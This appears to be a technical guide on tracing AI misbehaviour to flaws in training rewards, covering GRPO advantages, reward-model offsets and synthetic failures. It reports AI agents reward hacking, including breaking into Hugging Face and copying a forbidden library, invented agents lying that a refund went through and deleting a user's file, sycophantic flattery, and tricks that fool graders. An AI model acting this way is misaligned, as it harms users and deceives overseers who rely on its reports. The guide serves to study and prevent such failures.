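In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, published that August, OpenAI looked for the origins of this behaviour in earlier training episodes. It found episodes in which agents had received positive reward for using shortcuts that were clearly out of bounds. One agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It gained access anyway, copied the original into its submission, and was rewarded.

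OpenAI also reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating of this kind became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. We would expect this increase if the reward was reinforcing the cheating, but models would also find more shortcuts as they became more capable.

A program that checks whether the new library behaves like the original passes both a copy and an honest, complete recreation, so the two get the same score. It fails an honest but incomplete attempt, which therefore scores lower than the copy.

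Broken tasks make this worse. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every training task can be solved in the intended way. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task that has no legitimate solution. Seven are honest and score 0, while one uses a shortcut and scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the shortcut has an advantage of +0.875 and each honest attempt has one of −0.125. Training on this group makes cheating more likely and honest work less likely, even if the program checks the final result correctly.

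A failure can also score high because the data the program uses is wrong. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning swings back and forth between two answers. In one training episode, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It repeatedly calculated 24 but kept writing 48, which it finally submitted. The correct answer was 24, but the stored answer was wrong, and training had given the higher reward to 48. Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with a wrong stored answer. Inside the network, it found a feature promoting "48" that was already active during the problem statement, which suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

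If the check is pass-or-fail, re-scoring gives 1 for the answer 48 and 0 for the answer 24, a score gap of +1. The comparison code works as its programmers intended, so an investigator who read only the code would miss the error in the reference answer. It's therefore worth solving the problem independently before trusting the score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, were wrong. In a sample of tasks that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

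Sometimes the stored answer is right but the checking code is wrong. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four programs that check answers to mathematics problems. One of them accepts any number within 0.01% of the stored answer, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. In the tests, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the correct answer was smaller.

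These programs can also reject correct answers, which distorts the score gap too. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning, and the four programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten versions. Adding a full stop or a line break at the end often caused a rejection. If an investigator types out a correct answer to compare with a failed one and ends it with a full stop, both may score 0, which would wrongly suggest that the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones on this problem. Running the stored answer through the checker first, in the policy's usual format, will catch this.

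Training will spread a high-scoring failure only if the policy produces the behaviour often enough and the extra reward is reliable. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the researchers deliberately built faults into the checker. When the checker passed any response that contained the word "python", the policy ended up answering 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When it passed any response that opened with "Certainly", the rate of correct answers levelled off at 64.3%. When a fault worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

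### When the failure ties with acceptable behaviour

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix how a script exports dates. The training reward runs 12 tests. Two fail before the fix and should pass afterwards, and the other ten pass before the fix and should still pass. The reward is 1 if all 12 pass and 0 otherwise, which is the basic rule *SWE-Master* (2026) describes for training software agents. The user's folder also contains a file called notes.txt, which none of the tests open.

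| Episode | Tests passed | notes.txt | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fix | 12 of 12 | Intact | 1 |
| Same fix, but the assistant also deletes notes.txt | 12 of 12 | Gone | 1 |
| Incomplete fix | 11 of 12 | Intact | 0 |

The user would be furious about the second episode, but it gets exactly the same score as the clean fix because nothing in the program's code depends on the deleted file. An investigator can predict this tie without running anything by listing every file and value that the program reads and checking whether the misbehaviour changed any of them.

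Training can reinforce the deletion even when a fix with the deletion ties with a clean fix. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts: three clean fixes, two fixes with the deletion, and three incomplete fixes. The average reward is 0.625. All five attempts that passed the tests have an advantage of +0.375, including the two that deleted the user's file, so training makes the deletion more probable along with the fix. If all eight attempts had passed, every advantage would have been 0 and the group would have had no effect on the policy. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common and that one training method filters them out.

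The deletion may also help the policy succeed. Perhaps the old file sometimes interferes with the export, so that attempts with the deletion pass the tests 80% of the time and attempts without it pass 60%. Deleting the file then earns 0.2 more on average, and training will favour it. Comparing one clean success with one destructive success would miss this because both earn the same reward, but comparing pass rates over many logged attempts could reveal it.

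Some apparent ties disappear when the investigator includes every part of the calculation. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests with keys, rewarding it only for the chests. In test levels with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This detour did not lower the undiscounted total of its rewards, but training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, and the detour delayed the last chest. If each chest is worth 1 point and the detour moves the last one from step 100 to step 160, its discounted value drops from about 0.905 to 0.852. The agent's failure then scores slightly below the direct route.

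The usual way to break a tie is to add another check to the program. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested the effect of adding checks, using faulty tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that a model sends to other software, for example to schedule a meeting. A program that checked only whether the required fields were present accepted 87% of the faulty calls. Also checking the tool's name reduced this to 75%, and checking the values in the fields reduced it to 37%. After three more checks, for unexpected fields, duplicate fields and stray text around the request, the program accepted none. Ray wrote the faulty calls to target known weaknesses, so a real model would not produce them at these rates. Still, each kind of fault tied with a correct call until the program had a check for it.

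### Missing fields, timeouts and default values

Programs also return numbers in situations their authors didn't foresee. This matters especially in re-scoring, because a field missing from a deployment log can make the program run code that it rarely ran in training.

When data is missing, the score depends on the default value. Suppose a reward for landing a drone starts at 0 and subtracts points for each hard contact with the ground. If the contact data is missing and the program treats missing values as 0, a crash gets a perfect score. In a pass-or-fail reward, a default of 0 is the worst possible score. A program that searches the test output for the word "failed" may instead pass an episode whose tests never started, because the word never appears.

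A value can also be present but measure something other than what the reward program assumes. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) examined simulated training tasks written by AI agents, including some for a four-legged robot called Ant. In some of the Ant tasks, the reward was supposed to measure progress in a fixed direction across the floor, but the robot's velocity was recorded relative to its own body. The two velocities are the same while the robot faces the right way. If it turns round and walks back at one metre per second, its velocity relative to its body is still +1, so a program that confuses the two will reward it for going the wrong way, and the simulation will run without an error message.

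Sometimes a program reaches no verdict. One of the four answer checkers that Xin tested returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewritten correct answers, and all of those verdicts were right. It crashed on or otherwise failed to process the rest, which included every answer written as a set. Xin reports those cases as "N/A", not 0. Training code that turned every such crash into a 0 would have penalised every correct answer written as a set.

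Training methods differ in how they handle timeouts and server crashes. *SWE-Master* scales the reward when an agent runs out of time, steps or tokens, and excludes an episode from training if the agent's container (its isolated software environment) fails. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) also excludes episodes that end because of a server fault, since a server crash and a genuine failure would get the same pass-or-fail reward.

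Removing crashes before calculating the average gives a different result from removing them afterwards. Suppose that out of four attempts, two succeed, one fails and one ends in a server crash. If the crash counts as 0, the average is 0.5 and the genuine failure has an advantage of −0.5. If the software removes the crash first, the average is 0.67 and the genuine failure has an advantage of −0.67. *Explore More, Drift Less* removes crashes first so that they don't affect the other attempts.

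An agent that runs its own code can also cause crashes, and the software may record such a crash as a server fault. If it does, it drops the episode, and training never penalises the behaviour that caused the crash. An investigator who re-scores that episode as 0 would wrongly conclude that the reward had discouraged that behaviour.

A default 0 is therefore a poor basis for a diagnosis. Suppose a failed episode gets 0 because the checker crashed, and an acceptable episode gets 1. The score gap of −1 suggests that the reward wasn't at fault, but the program never evaluated the failed episode. If the same thing happened during training, the 0 affected the policy, since the training algorithm treats it like any other reward. The investigator should keep the score and record separately whether it came from a completed check. *iCoder-27B* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for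 a coding model that makes this easy, with three verdicts: pass, fail and unjudged.

Even a completed check can return a 0 that has nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. In about 18% of the corner-maze levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated with the cheese in the corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy scored 0. The researchers also tried a training method that selected levels for low scores instead of high regret. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels it collected were impossible, and the resulting policies performed badly even on ordinary levels. Anyone who searches logs for failures by picking the lowest scores risks the same mistake, and should first check whether any behaviour could have scored higher on those tasks.

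## Choosing what to compare the failure's score with

A mouse that scores 0 in a maze with no route to the cheese has done as well as any mouse could. A reward model's score is even harder to interpret on its own, because its zero point is arbitrary and can differ between prompts.

In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop's support agent for a refund. The refund tool returns an error, and the agent tells the customer that the refund went through. The training reward adds a database check, which gives 1 if the database shows the refund and 0 if it doesn't, to a reward model's score for the reply. The false claim gets 0 from the check and 1.8 from the reward model. The reward encouraged this claim, because the agent's honest replies to the same customer scored lower. But the reward model's scores averaged 2.4 across the whole training run, so an investigator who compares 1.8 with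 that average will wrongly conclude that the reward discouraged the claim.

### Why scores on different prompts aren't comparable

Most reward models learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt. Take a trained reward model $r$ and add to its scores any quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the reply:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

For any two replies $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the added quantity cancels:

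$$r'(x,a) - r'(x,b) = \big[r(x,a)+c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,b)+c(x)\big] = r(x,a) - r(x,b)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, so the two models predict the same preferences and have the same loss on every training pair. The offset could be +5 for refund requests and −3 for poems, and no amount of such data would reveal it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that the offset also doesn't change the best policy under the usual form of training, which maximises reward while penalising drift from the starting model.

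Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, faced this problem when they combined the scores of several reward models. The median or minimum of the scores is meaningless if each model has its own offsets, so they added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. They note that reward models trained on ratings of single replies don't have this problem in theory, because a rating fixes the level of a score as well as the differences between scores.

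In practice, scores vary a lot between prompts, however the reward model was trained. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between replies to the same prompt. The share was 34% to 64% for six reward models, three of which had learned from ratings of single replies. Human ratings of the same replies showed almost no variation between prompts. Fixed thresholds also transferred badly. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the replies in one half of a dataset kept 46% to 60% of those in a related dataset. A rule such as "anything above 3 is good" is therefore unsafe on a new set of prompts.

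Some of the difference in scores between prompts does reflect the quality of the replies, though. On another dataset, where human ratings varied between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of six models to pick the best 30% of replies. Subtracting a prompt's typical score first made the selection worse for all six, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. If every reply to a prompt scores low, they may all be poor. Differences between prompts can therefore help someone searching logs for bad replies, but they can't show whether training favoured one reply to a prompt over another.

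Programmed rewards in simulators can contain a similar offset. Designers often add points for progress through potential-based shaping. They assign each state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a long episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that such shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of episodes only if they start from the same state or the same distribution of states.

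Suppose a drone earns a point for every metre it gets closer to its landing pad and loses 20 points for a hard landing. A drone that starts 50 metres away and lands hard on the pad scores 30. One that starts 10 metres away and lands gently scores 10. A gentle landing from 50 metres away would have scored 50.

In a conversation, the starting state is everything that comes before the reply. A fair comparison for the false refund claim needs the same system prompt, customer message and tool error.

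### The comparison that training makes

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of $G$ replies to one prompt. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give the formula for the advantage of reply $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reply's own reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards, and $s_r$ is their standard deviation.

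An offset $c(x)$ raises $r_i$ and the group mean by the same amount, so it cancels here too. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of multiplying all the rewards by a positive number.

Suppose the support agent wrote four replies after the tool error:

| Reply | Database check | Reward model | Total minus group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 0 | 1.8 | +0.6 | +1.70 |
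| Honest reply 1 | 0 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.28 |
| Honest reply 2 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.57 |
| Honest reply 3 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.85 |

The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.35. Training on this group makes the false claim more probable and all three honest replies less probable, whether or not the reward model was right to score the claim 1.8. The database check has no influence, since no reply can make a broken tool issue a refund. The calculation doesn't use the run-wide average of 2.4, which comes mostly from other prompts, perhaps including many where the refund tool worked and the agent had good news to report.

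Software packages define the standard deviation in two ways. Dividing the sum of squares by the number of replies gives a standard deviation of 0.35, as in the table, while dividing by one less than that number gives 0.41 and an advantage of about +1.5. An investigator whose advantages all differ from those in the training log by the same factor should first check which definition the training code uses.

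The size of the advantage is a poor guide to the size of the score gap. In a group of four, the largest possible advantage under the first definition is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. A reply reaches it by outscoring three tied replies, whether by 0.01 points or by 10. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two replies, the division leaves only the sign of the difference.

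Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies rare successes. For the lone shortcut among eight attempts at an unsolvable task, it raises the advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. Liu and colleagues name two methods that only subtract the mean, Dr. GRPO and the one used for the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. The investigator should therefore look up the formula in the training code and report the raw score gap alongside the advantage.

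The advantage also depends on what else the policy produces. Suppose that later in training, three of the four replies make the false claim and score 1.8 each, while one honest reply scores 1.1. Each false claim has an advantage of only +0.58, although it still scores 0.7 more than the honest reply. Once all four replies make the false claim, every advantage is 0. An investigator who samples only from the finished policy could then conclude that the reward neither favours nor penalises lying, when it has already trained the agent to stop giving honest replies. Sampling from an earlier checkpoint, saved while the behaviour was still spreading, avoids this mistake.

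Small groups can also exaggerate how much better a pass is than average when the reward is pass-or-fail. If a policy passes a task 99% of the time, a passing attempt is only 0.01 better than average. But a group in which every attempt passes has no effect on training, and in a group of eight with at least one failure, a pass is at least 0.125 above the group's mean. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that this overestimate on very easy tasks remains after dividing by the standard deviation. The advantage still has the right sign, but estimating how a failure compares with the policy's true average takes many more samples than one training group contains.

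### Which baseline to use

| Baseline | What the comparison tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One acceptable episode | Whether the reward scores this failure above acceptable behaviour | A single pair may be unusual |
| Other samples from the policy on the same task | Whether training would make the failure more probable | The result changes as the policy changes |
| A human demonstration | Whether good behaviour that the policy may never produce would score higher | Human replies differ from the policy's in length and style |
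| A full ranking of many episodes | How well the reward orders behaviour in general | One serious misordering barely changes the result |

The acceptable episode must involve the same obstacle as the failure. If the investigator picks a conversation in which the refund tool worked, the database check gives that episode an extra point, and the comparison mostly measures whether the tool was working. The choice among valid episodes also affects the result: the score gap is +0.7 against the best-scoring honest reply in the table and +0.9 against the worst. The investigator should therefore choose the comparison before looking at the scores, or report all three comparisons. Using an edited copy of the failure as the comparison avoids much of this choice, because only the misbehaviour changes.

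Comparing the failure's score with those of other samples from the policy is closest to what training does, and these samples are easy to generate from a language model. However, they may all be bad. If the policy never admits that the tool failed, its samples won't include an honest reply to score, and the investigator has to get one from somewhere else.

A human demonstration fills this gap. Suppose an experienced support worker writes, "I'm sorry, the refund didn't go through. I've passed it to a colleague who will process it today." The reward model gives this reply 2.0, which is 0.2 more than the false claim. On this pair, Ng's test attributes the failure to the learning algorithm, because the policy didn't find a better reply that scored higher. The group of four samples points to the reward, because the lie scored higher than each of the three honest replies. Both findings are correct.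 More exploration might lead the agent to the better reply, but until it does, training will teach it to lie. The developers should therefore fix the reward even though it passed the test against the human.

The human's reply might also have scored well for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as length or a polite tone. Replies borrowed from another language model raise the same concern. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran experiments on subtracting a prompt's typical score, which they estimated from replies by two small language models. Those replies were two to three times as long as the ones being evaluated. Using replies from only one of the two models changed the results slightly, by at most 0.09 points on the 0-to-4 scale, but the amount depended on the model, which shows that the choice of who writes the replies can affect the baseline.

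### Ranking many episodes

A pair or a small group shows how the reward treats one failure. To find out whether the reward orders behaviour sensibly in general, Muslimani and colleagues propose the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. People compare pairs of episodes, the reward scores the same episodes, and the coefficient measures how well the two orderings agree:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

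Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the people and the reward order the same way, and $Q$ is the number they order in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the people's judgement. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Their example is a car that can drive safely to its destination for 10 points, stay parked for 0, or crash for −50. They add a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving safely and a 10% chance of crashing, which averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ points. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67.

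In the refund example, suppose people prefer every honest reply to the false claim but have no preference among the honest replies. The reward model orders the three pairs that include the false claim the wrong way round. People rate the other three pairs as ties, but the reward model does not. The coefficient is $-3/\sqrt{3 \times 6}$, or −0.71. The database check on its own gives every reply the same score, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0 and the coefficient is undefined. This may happen often with a pass-or-fail reward, so an investigator using one should report the number of ties separately.

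A high coefficient can hide the failure under investigation. Twelve episodes make 66 pairs. If the reward orders 65 of them correctly but scores the false claim above one honest reply, the coefficient is still 0.97. The investigator should therefore list the result of every pair that includes the failure.

The number of episodes people need to rank depends on the task. In a small grid world where an agent looks for food and water, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 episodes correlated highly with those from 1,200. They chose varied behaviour, using agents partly trained under different rewards. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), however, found that in a racing game the coefficient reliably predicted which rewards would produce preferred drivers only with enough human preferences. The main experiments in that study collected 10 preferences per round for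 at most four rounds, which the researchers considered too few for the coefficient to have helped much.

Some evidence suggests that the coefficient helps people choose and design rewards. When 11 reinforcement learning practitioners had to pick the better of two reward functions for the grid world, they succeeded 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The "expert" ranking in that study came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no human error.

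*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used real human judgements and a harder task. Another 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the rewards from the six people who had the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who saw only the episodes' scores. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny and each group's standard error was about 20 percentage points.

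*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, published in 2026, introduces a successor called the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient. It needs pairs of episodes that start from the same state, one by an expert and one by a weaker policy. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, compute it as follows:

1. Estimate from the expert's episodes how valuable each action is in each state.
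2. Train a policy to imitate the weaker episodes.
3. Move that policy towards the expert's behaviour in small steps, saving versions along the way. The method's theory says that each exact step improves the policy.
4. Run the saved versions from the same starting states and score their episodes with the reward.
5. Check how closely the order of the scores matches the order in which the method produced the versions, using Spearman's rank correlation.

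They tested it on rewards they had deliberately spoiled by adding a bonus for an irrelevant second goal. In a grid world where the agent has to find a key and open a door, the new coefficient was 0.98 for the true reward, 0.64 with a small bonus and 0.48 with a large one. The older coefficient was 1.0 for all three. The results were similar on a simulated running robot.

Part of this advantage comes from the test's design. The older coefficient compared only expert episodes with mediocre ones, and every reward that ranked the expert episodes first got full marks. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using a wider variety of episodes, which might have exposed the bonus. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs enough data to estimate the value of actions, and that a high result applies only to the kinds of behaviour in the supplied episodes. The range from mediocre to expert agents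 may not include one that lies about refunds, so an investigator studying that kind of failure still has to score the failure itself.

### Scoring each component separately

When a training reward has several components, the total can hide which one caused the problem. The refund example is simple because the reward model contributes all of the score gap and the database check contributes none. In other cases, some components increase the gap while others reduce it.

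OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why this matters. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company believes its changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

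OpenAI published no component scores, but invented ones can show how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 1 point below a candid one, and the thumbs reward scores it 2 points above. Under the primary reward alone, the gap is −1. With weights of 0.6 on the primary reward and 0.4 on the thumbs reward, it becomes

$$0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 2 = +0.2.$$

The primary reward penalizes flattery as much as before, but training now encourages it. An investigator who saw only the total reward would know it had a fault but not which component to fix, and one who tested only the primary reward would find nothing wrong with it. A table of each component's gap, its weight, and the product of the two is more useful.

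OpenAI's account also shows the limits of testing changes one at a time. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the tests before launch, including a small user trial, looked good overall, though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and said the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. A re-score that leaves out memory could therefore miss part of the effect.

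The result can also depend on how the training algorithm combines the reward components. Ordinary GRPO adds them before computing the advantage, and Liu and colleagues show that this discards information. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail components and a group of two replies, one of which passes neither check. The other reply gets the same advantage whether it passes one check or both. In a group of three, suppose two replies pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. Every total is 1, so every advantage is 0, although the replies behave differently.

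Their alternative computes a separate advantage for each component and then adds the results. Suppose the shop's developers add an honesty check that gives 0.3 to honest replies and 0 to the false claim:

| Reply | Reward model | Honesty check | Advantage if components are added first | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 1.8 | 0 | +1.65 | −0.03 |
| Honest reply 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.11 | +0.29 |
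| Honest reply 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.55 | +0.01 |
| Honest reply 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.99 | −0.27 |

Under ordinary GRPO, the honesty check's score is too small to matter, and the false claim still gets a clearly positive advantage. If the algorithm computes a separate advantage for each reward component, the components count equally regardless of scale, and the false claim's total advantage is slightly negative. The scores are the same in both cases, so an investigator needs to know the algorithm to tell whether training encouraged or discouraged the claim.

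Some rewards also make one component conditional on another. For example, points for a friendly tone might count only if the response passes the honesty check. The replay has to apply the same condition, because simply adding up the components would give the false claim points it would not have received in training.

### From one episode to a recurring behaviour

A comparison on one task shows how the reward scores the behaviour on that task. If a behaviour keeps appearing across many tasks, the investigator can search the training records for outputs with and without it and compare their rewards. This is how OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to the reward for the Nerdy personality.

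OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit increased again with GPT-5.4. By OpenAI's figures, responses from the Nerdy personality contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as other responses. That was a good reason to examine the Nerdy training, but it didn't show that the reward was responsible, because the personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could have produced some of the mentions without the reward.

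The evidence about the reward came from the same-task comparison, which OpenAI ran with help from its coding agent, Codex. The Nerdy reward stood out from the other reward signals by favouring the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing outputs within the same task is essential, as an invented example shows. Suppose two prompts have ten outputs each. One asks for a story, and its outputs without goblins score 5. The other asks for tax advice, and its outputs without goblins score 1. On both prompts, mentioning a goblin lowers the score by 0.2 points. Eight of the stories mention goblins, but only one of the tax answers does. Pooling all 20 outputs gives an average of 4.36 with goblins and 1.73 without, so mentioning a goblin seems to raise the score by 2.6 points. Comparing within each prompt gives the correct effect, −0.2 points.

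OpenAI's account gives the share of datasets with a positive gap, but not the size of the gaps, error bars, the number of datasets or any controls for length and style, so the share can be interpreted in several ways.

If creature words made no difference, about half the datasets would show a positive gap. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. A fair coin tossed 21 times comes up heads at least 16 times in only 1.3% of cases. But the investigators were comparing several reward signals, and if there were 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one would look this lopsided by luck is about 23%. With 42 or more datasets, luck would be much less plausible. A reader with access to the data could calculate the average gap and get an error bar by resampling whole tasks at random, since outputs on the same task aren't independent. Modrzejewski and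 Radzikowski did something similar with prompts.

A positive gap could be 0.01 points or 1 point. Dividing it by the typical standard deviation within a task shows how much it contributes to the advantage. For example, a gap of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.35 adds about 0.14 to the advantage. That may be enough to spread a habit over thousands of training steps, but other parts of the reward could cancel it.

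**Length and style.** Outputs with goblins may also be longer or more playful. The Nerdy reward was supposed to encourage playfulness, so it could have favoured these outputs without placing any value on goblins. One way to check is to fit a regression to the reward $r_{ti}$ of output $i$ on task $t$:

$$r_{ti} = \alpha_t + \beta\, g_{ti} + \lambda\, \ell_{ti} + \kappa\, p_{ti} + \varepsilon_{ti}$$

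Here $g$ is 1 if the output contains a creature word and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is its length, $p$ is a playfulness rating from a separate grader, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. The constant $\alpha_t$ for each task absorbs the prompt offset. The coefficient $\beta$ estimates how much a creature word adds to the score when outputs are equally long and playful. Replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in the same outputs and scoring them again would be a more direct test.

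The answer affects the remedy. If $\beta$ stays large, the reward has a specific bias towards creatures, and the developers can try to remove it while keeping the reward for playfulness. If $\beta$ falls to zero, the reward is for playfulness, and the goblins are a side effect. Another verbal habit might then replace the goblins if they were removed. OpenAI's account supports both readings. The company writes that it had given "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but it also describes a loop that starts with a reward for playful style, after which some of the rewarded outputs happen to contain a verbal tic. The models had also started mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

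Repeating the audit with ordinary words that are about as common as "goblin" would be a useful control. If the Nerdy reward favoured outputs with those words in half of the datasets, the 76.2% would stand out. If it favoured them in 70%, the audit's result would mostly reflect that longer outputs score higher and contain more words of every kind.

Same-task comparisons also have to cover contexts where the reward never applied, because a habit can spread to them, as the goblins did. An investigator who finds such a habit in an ordinary conversation can score both the original and a version without the habit under every reward used to train the policy, including rewards meant for other settings. If the original scores higher under one of them, that reward is a possible source of the habit.

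Even this can miss behaviour that spreads by imitation. OpenAI describes how developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce them without using a reward. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before the investigators found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with those words. Removing the reward would not have removed those examples, so OpenAI also filtered the training data.

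## Constructing synthetic failures

If a failure's log is missing or can't be replayed, the investigator can build a synthetic failure. Synthetic failures can also help when the log is complete. If a support agent falsely reports a refund once in 5,000 conversations, there may be too few examples to tell how often the reward favours the lie. A real lie also tends to differ from an honest reply in several ways. For example, it may also be shorter and more cheerful. To find out which difference affects the score, the investigator needs two replies that differ in only one of these ways.

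A synthetic failure's score is a good estimate of the original failure's score only if the two episodes are alike in everything that affects the reward.

### Scripts, edited pairs and injected errors

In a simulator, the simplest method is to script the actions. The investigator writes a fixed sequence of movements or commands that produces the failure, runs it in the training environment and scores the result with the reward program. A script can also make the failure gradually worse, to find the point where the reward starts to rank it below acceptable behaviour. In the helicopter example, the pilot's landing had a bump rating of 1 and scored 59 points under reward B. If a script lands the helicopter half a metre from the target and makes each landing rougher than the last, the score doesn't fall to 59 until the bump rating reaches 7.

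Scripts work well for programmed rewards that check positions, files or databases. They work less well if an LLM grader also reads the agent's explanations, because the investigator has to write those explanations, and their wording can affect the score.

For rewards that score text, the usual method is to make pairs of replies that differ in one feature. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether a reward model favoured replies containing the keyword "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts that the reward model had not been trained on, a language model wrote two replies with similar content, only one of which contained the keyword. Replies with the keyword scored 5.84 on average and those without it 5.23, and the reply with the keyword scored higher in 76.9% of pairs. Four reward models from other developers gave lower average scores to the replies with the keyword than to those without it. If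 the replies with the keyword had simply been better written, these other models would probably have favoured them too.

Another option is to inject an error into a successful episode. In the coding example, the investigator could take a clean fix, insert a command that deletes notes.txt, and use the original episode as the acceptable comparison. The later steps have to stay consistent with the change, or a grader may penalise the contradiction instead of the deletion. For example, a later file listing must no longer include notes.txt. The safest approach is to rerun the remaining commands in a sandbox and record the new outputs. Injected errors are also useful for testing reward models on whole agent episodes, and one benchmark mixes them with real failures.

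### Failures written to order

A language model can write a failure from a description, which is faster than editing by hand and produces many examples of the same type, but it is hard to know what score each example deserves. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited a language model they had trained to grade answers to questions about images against a separate checklist for each question. To know the correct scores, they labelled each failure separately on every criterion.

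For most failures, the writing model received the question, a real response, the checklist and a failure type. It rewrote the response to show that type of failure. It then graded the new response strictly against the checklist, recording what the response stated for each criterion and whether that deserved 0, 0.5 or 1 credit. Two other language models checked that the labels fitted the response and that the failure was of the intended type. The researchers also used simple programs to remove responses that contained the correct answer by accident.

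The labels matter because a failed response can deserve some credit. A response that reads a chart correctly but never answers the question should still pass the criterion about reading the chart. An investigator with only the label "failure" would count that credit as a grading error.

The audit used 250 responses of each type. The false-positive rate is how often the grader gave credit that the response did not deserve:

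| Failure type | What the response does | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | Discusses the problem but never commits to an answer | 11.5% |
| Irrelevant | Writes fluently about something else | 1.5% |
| Wrong but plausible | Gets at least one important part of the answer wrong | 5.6% |
| Adversarial | Uses a trick designed to win undeserved credit | 18.0% |

For the adversarial type, Yu and colleagues first searched for tricks that worked on the grader. One was to replace the answer with an impressive technical description, and another was to present a complicated formula and assert that it simplifies to the right result. The 18% rate applies to attacks chosen because they worked, so it doesn't estimate how often the grader errs on ordinary training episodes.

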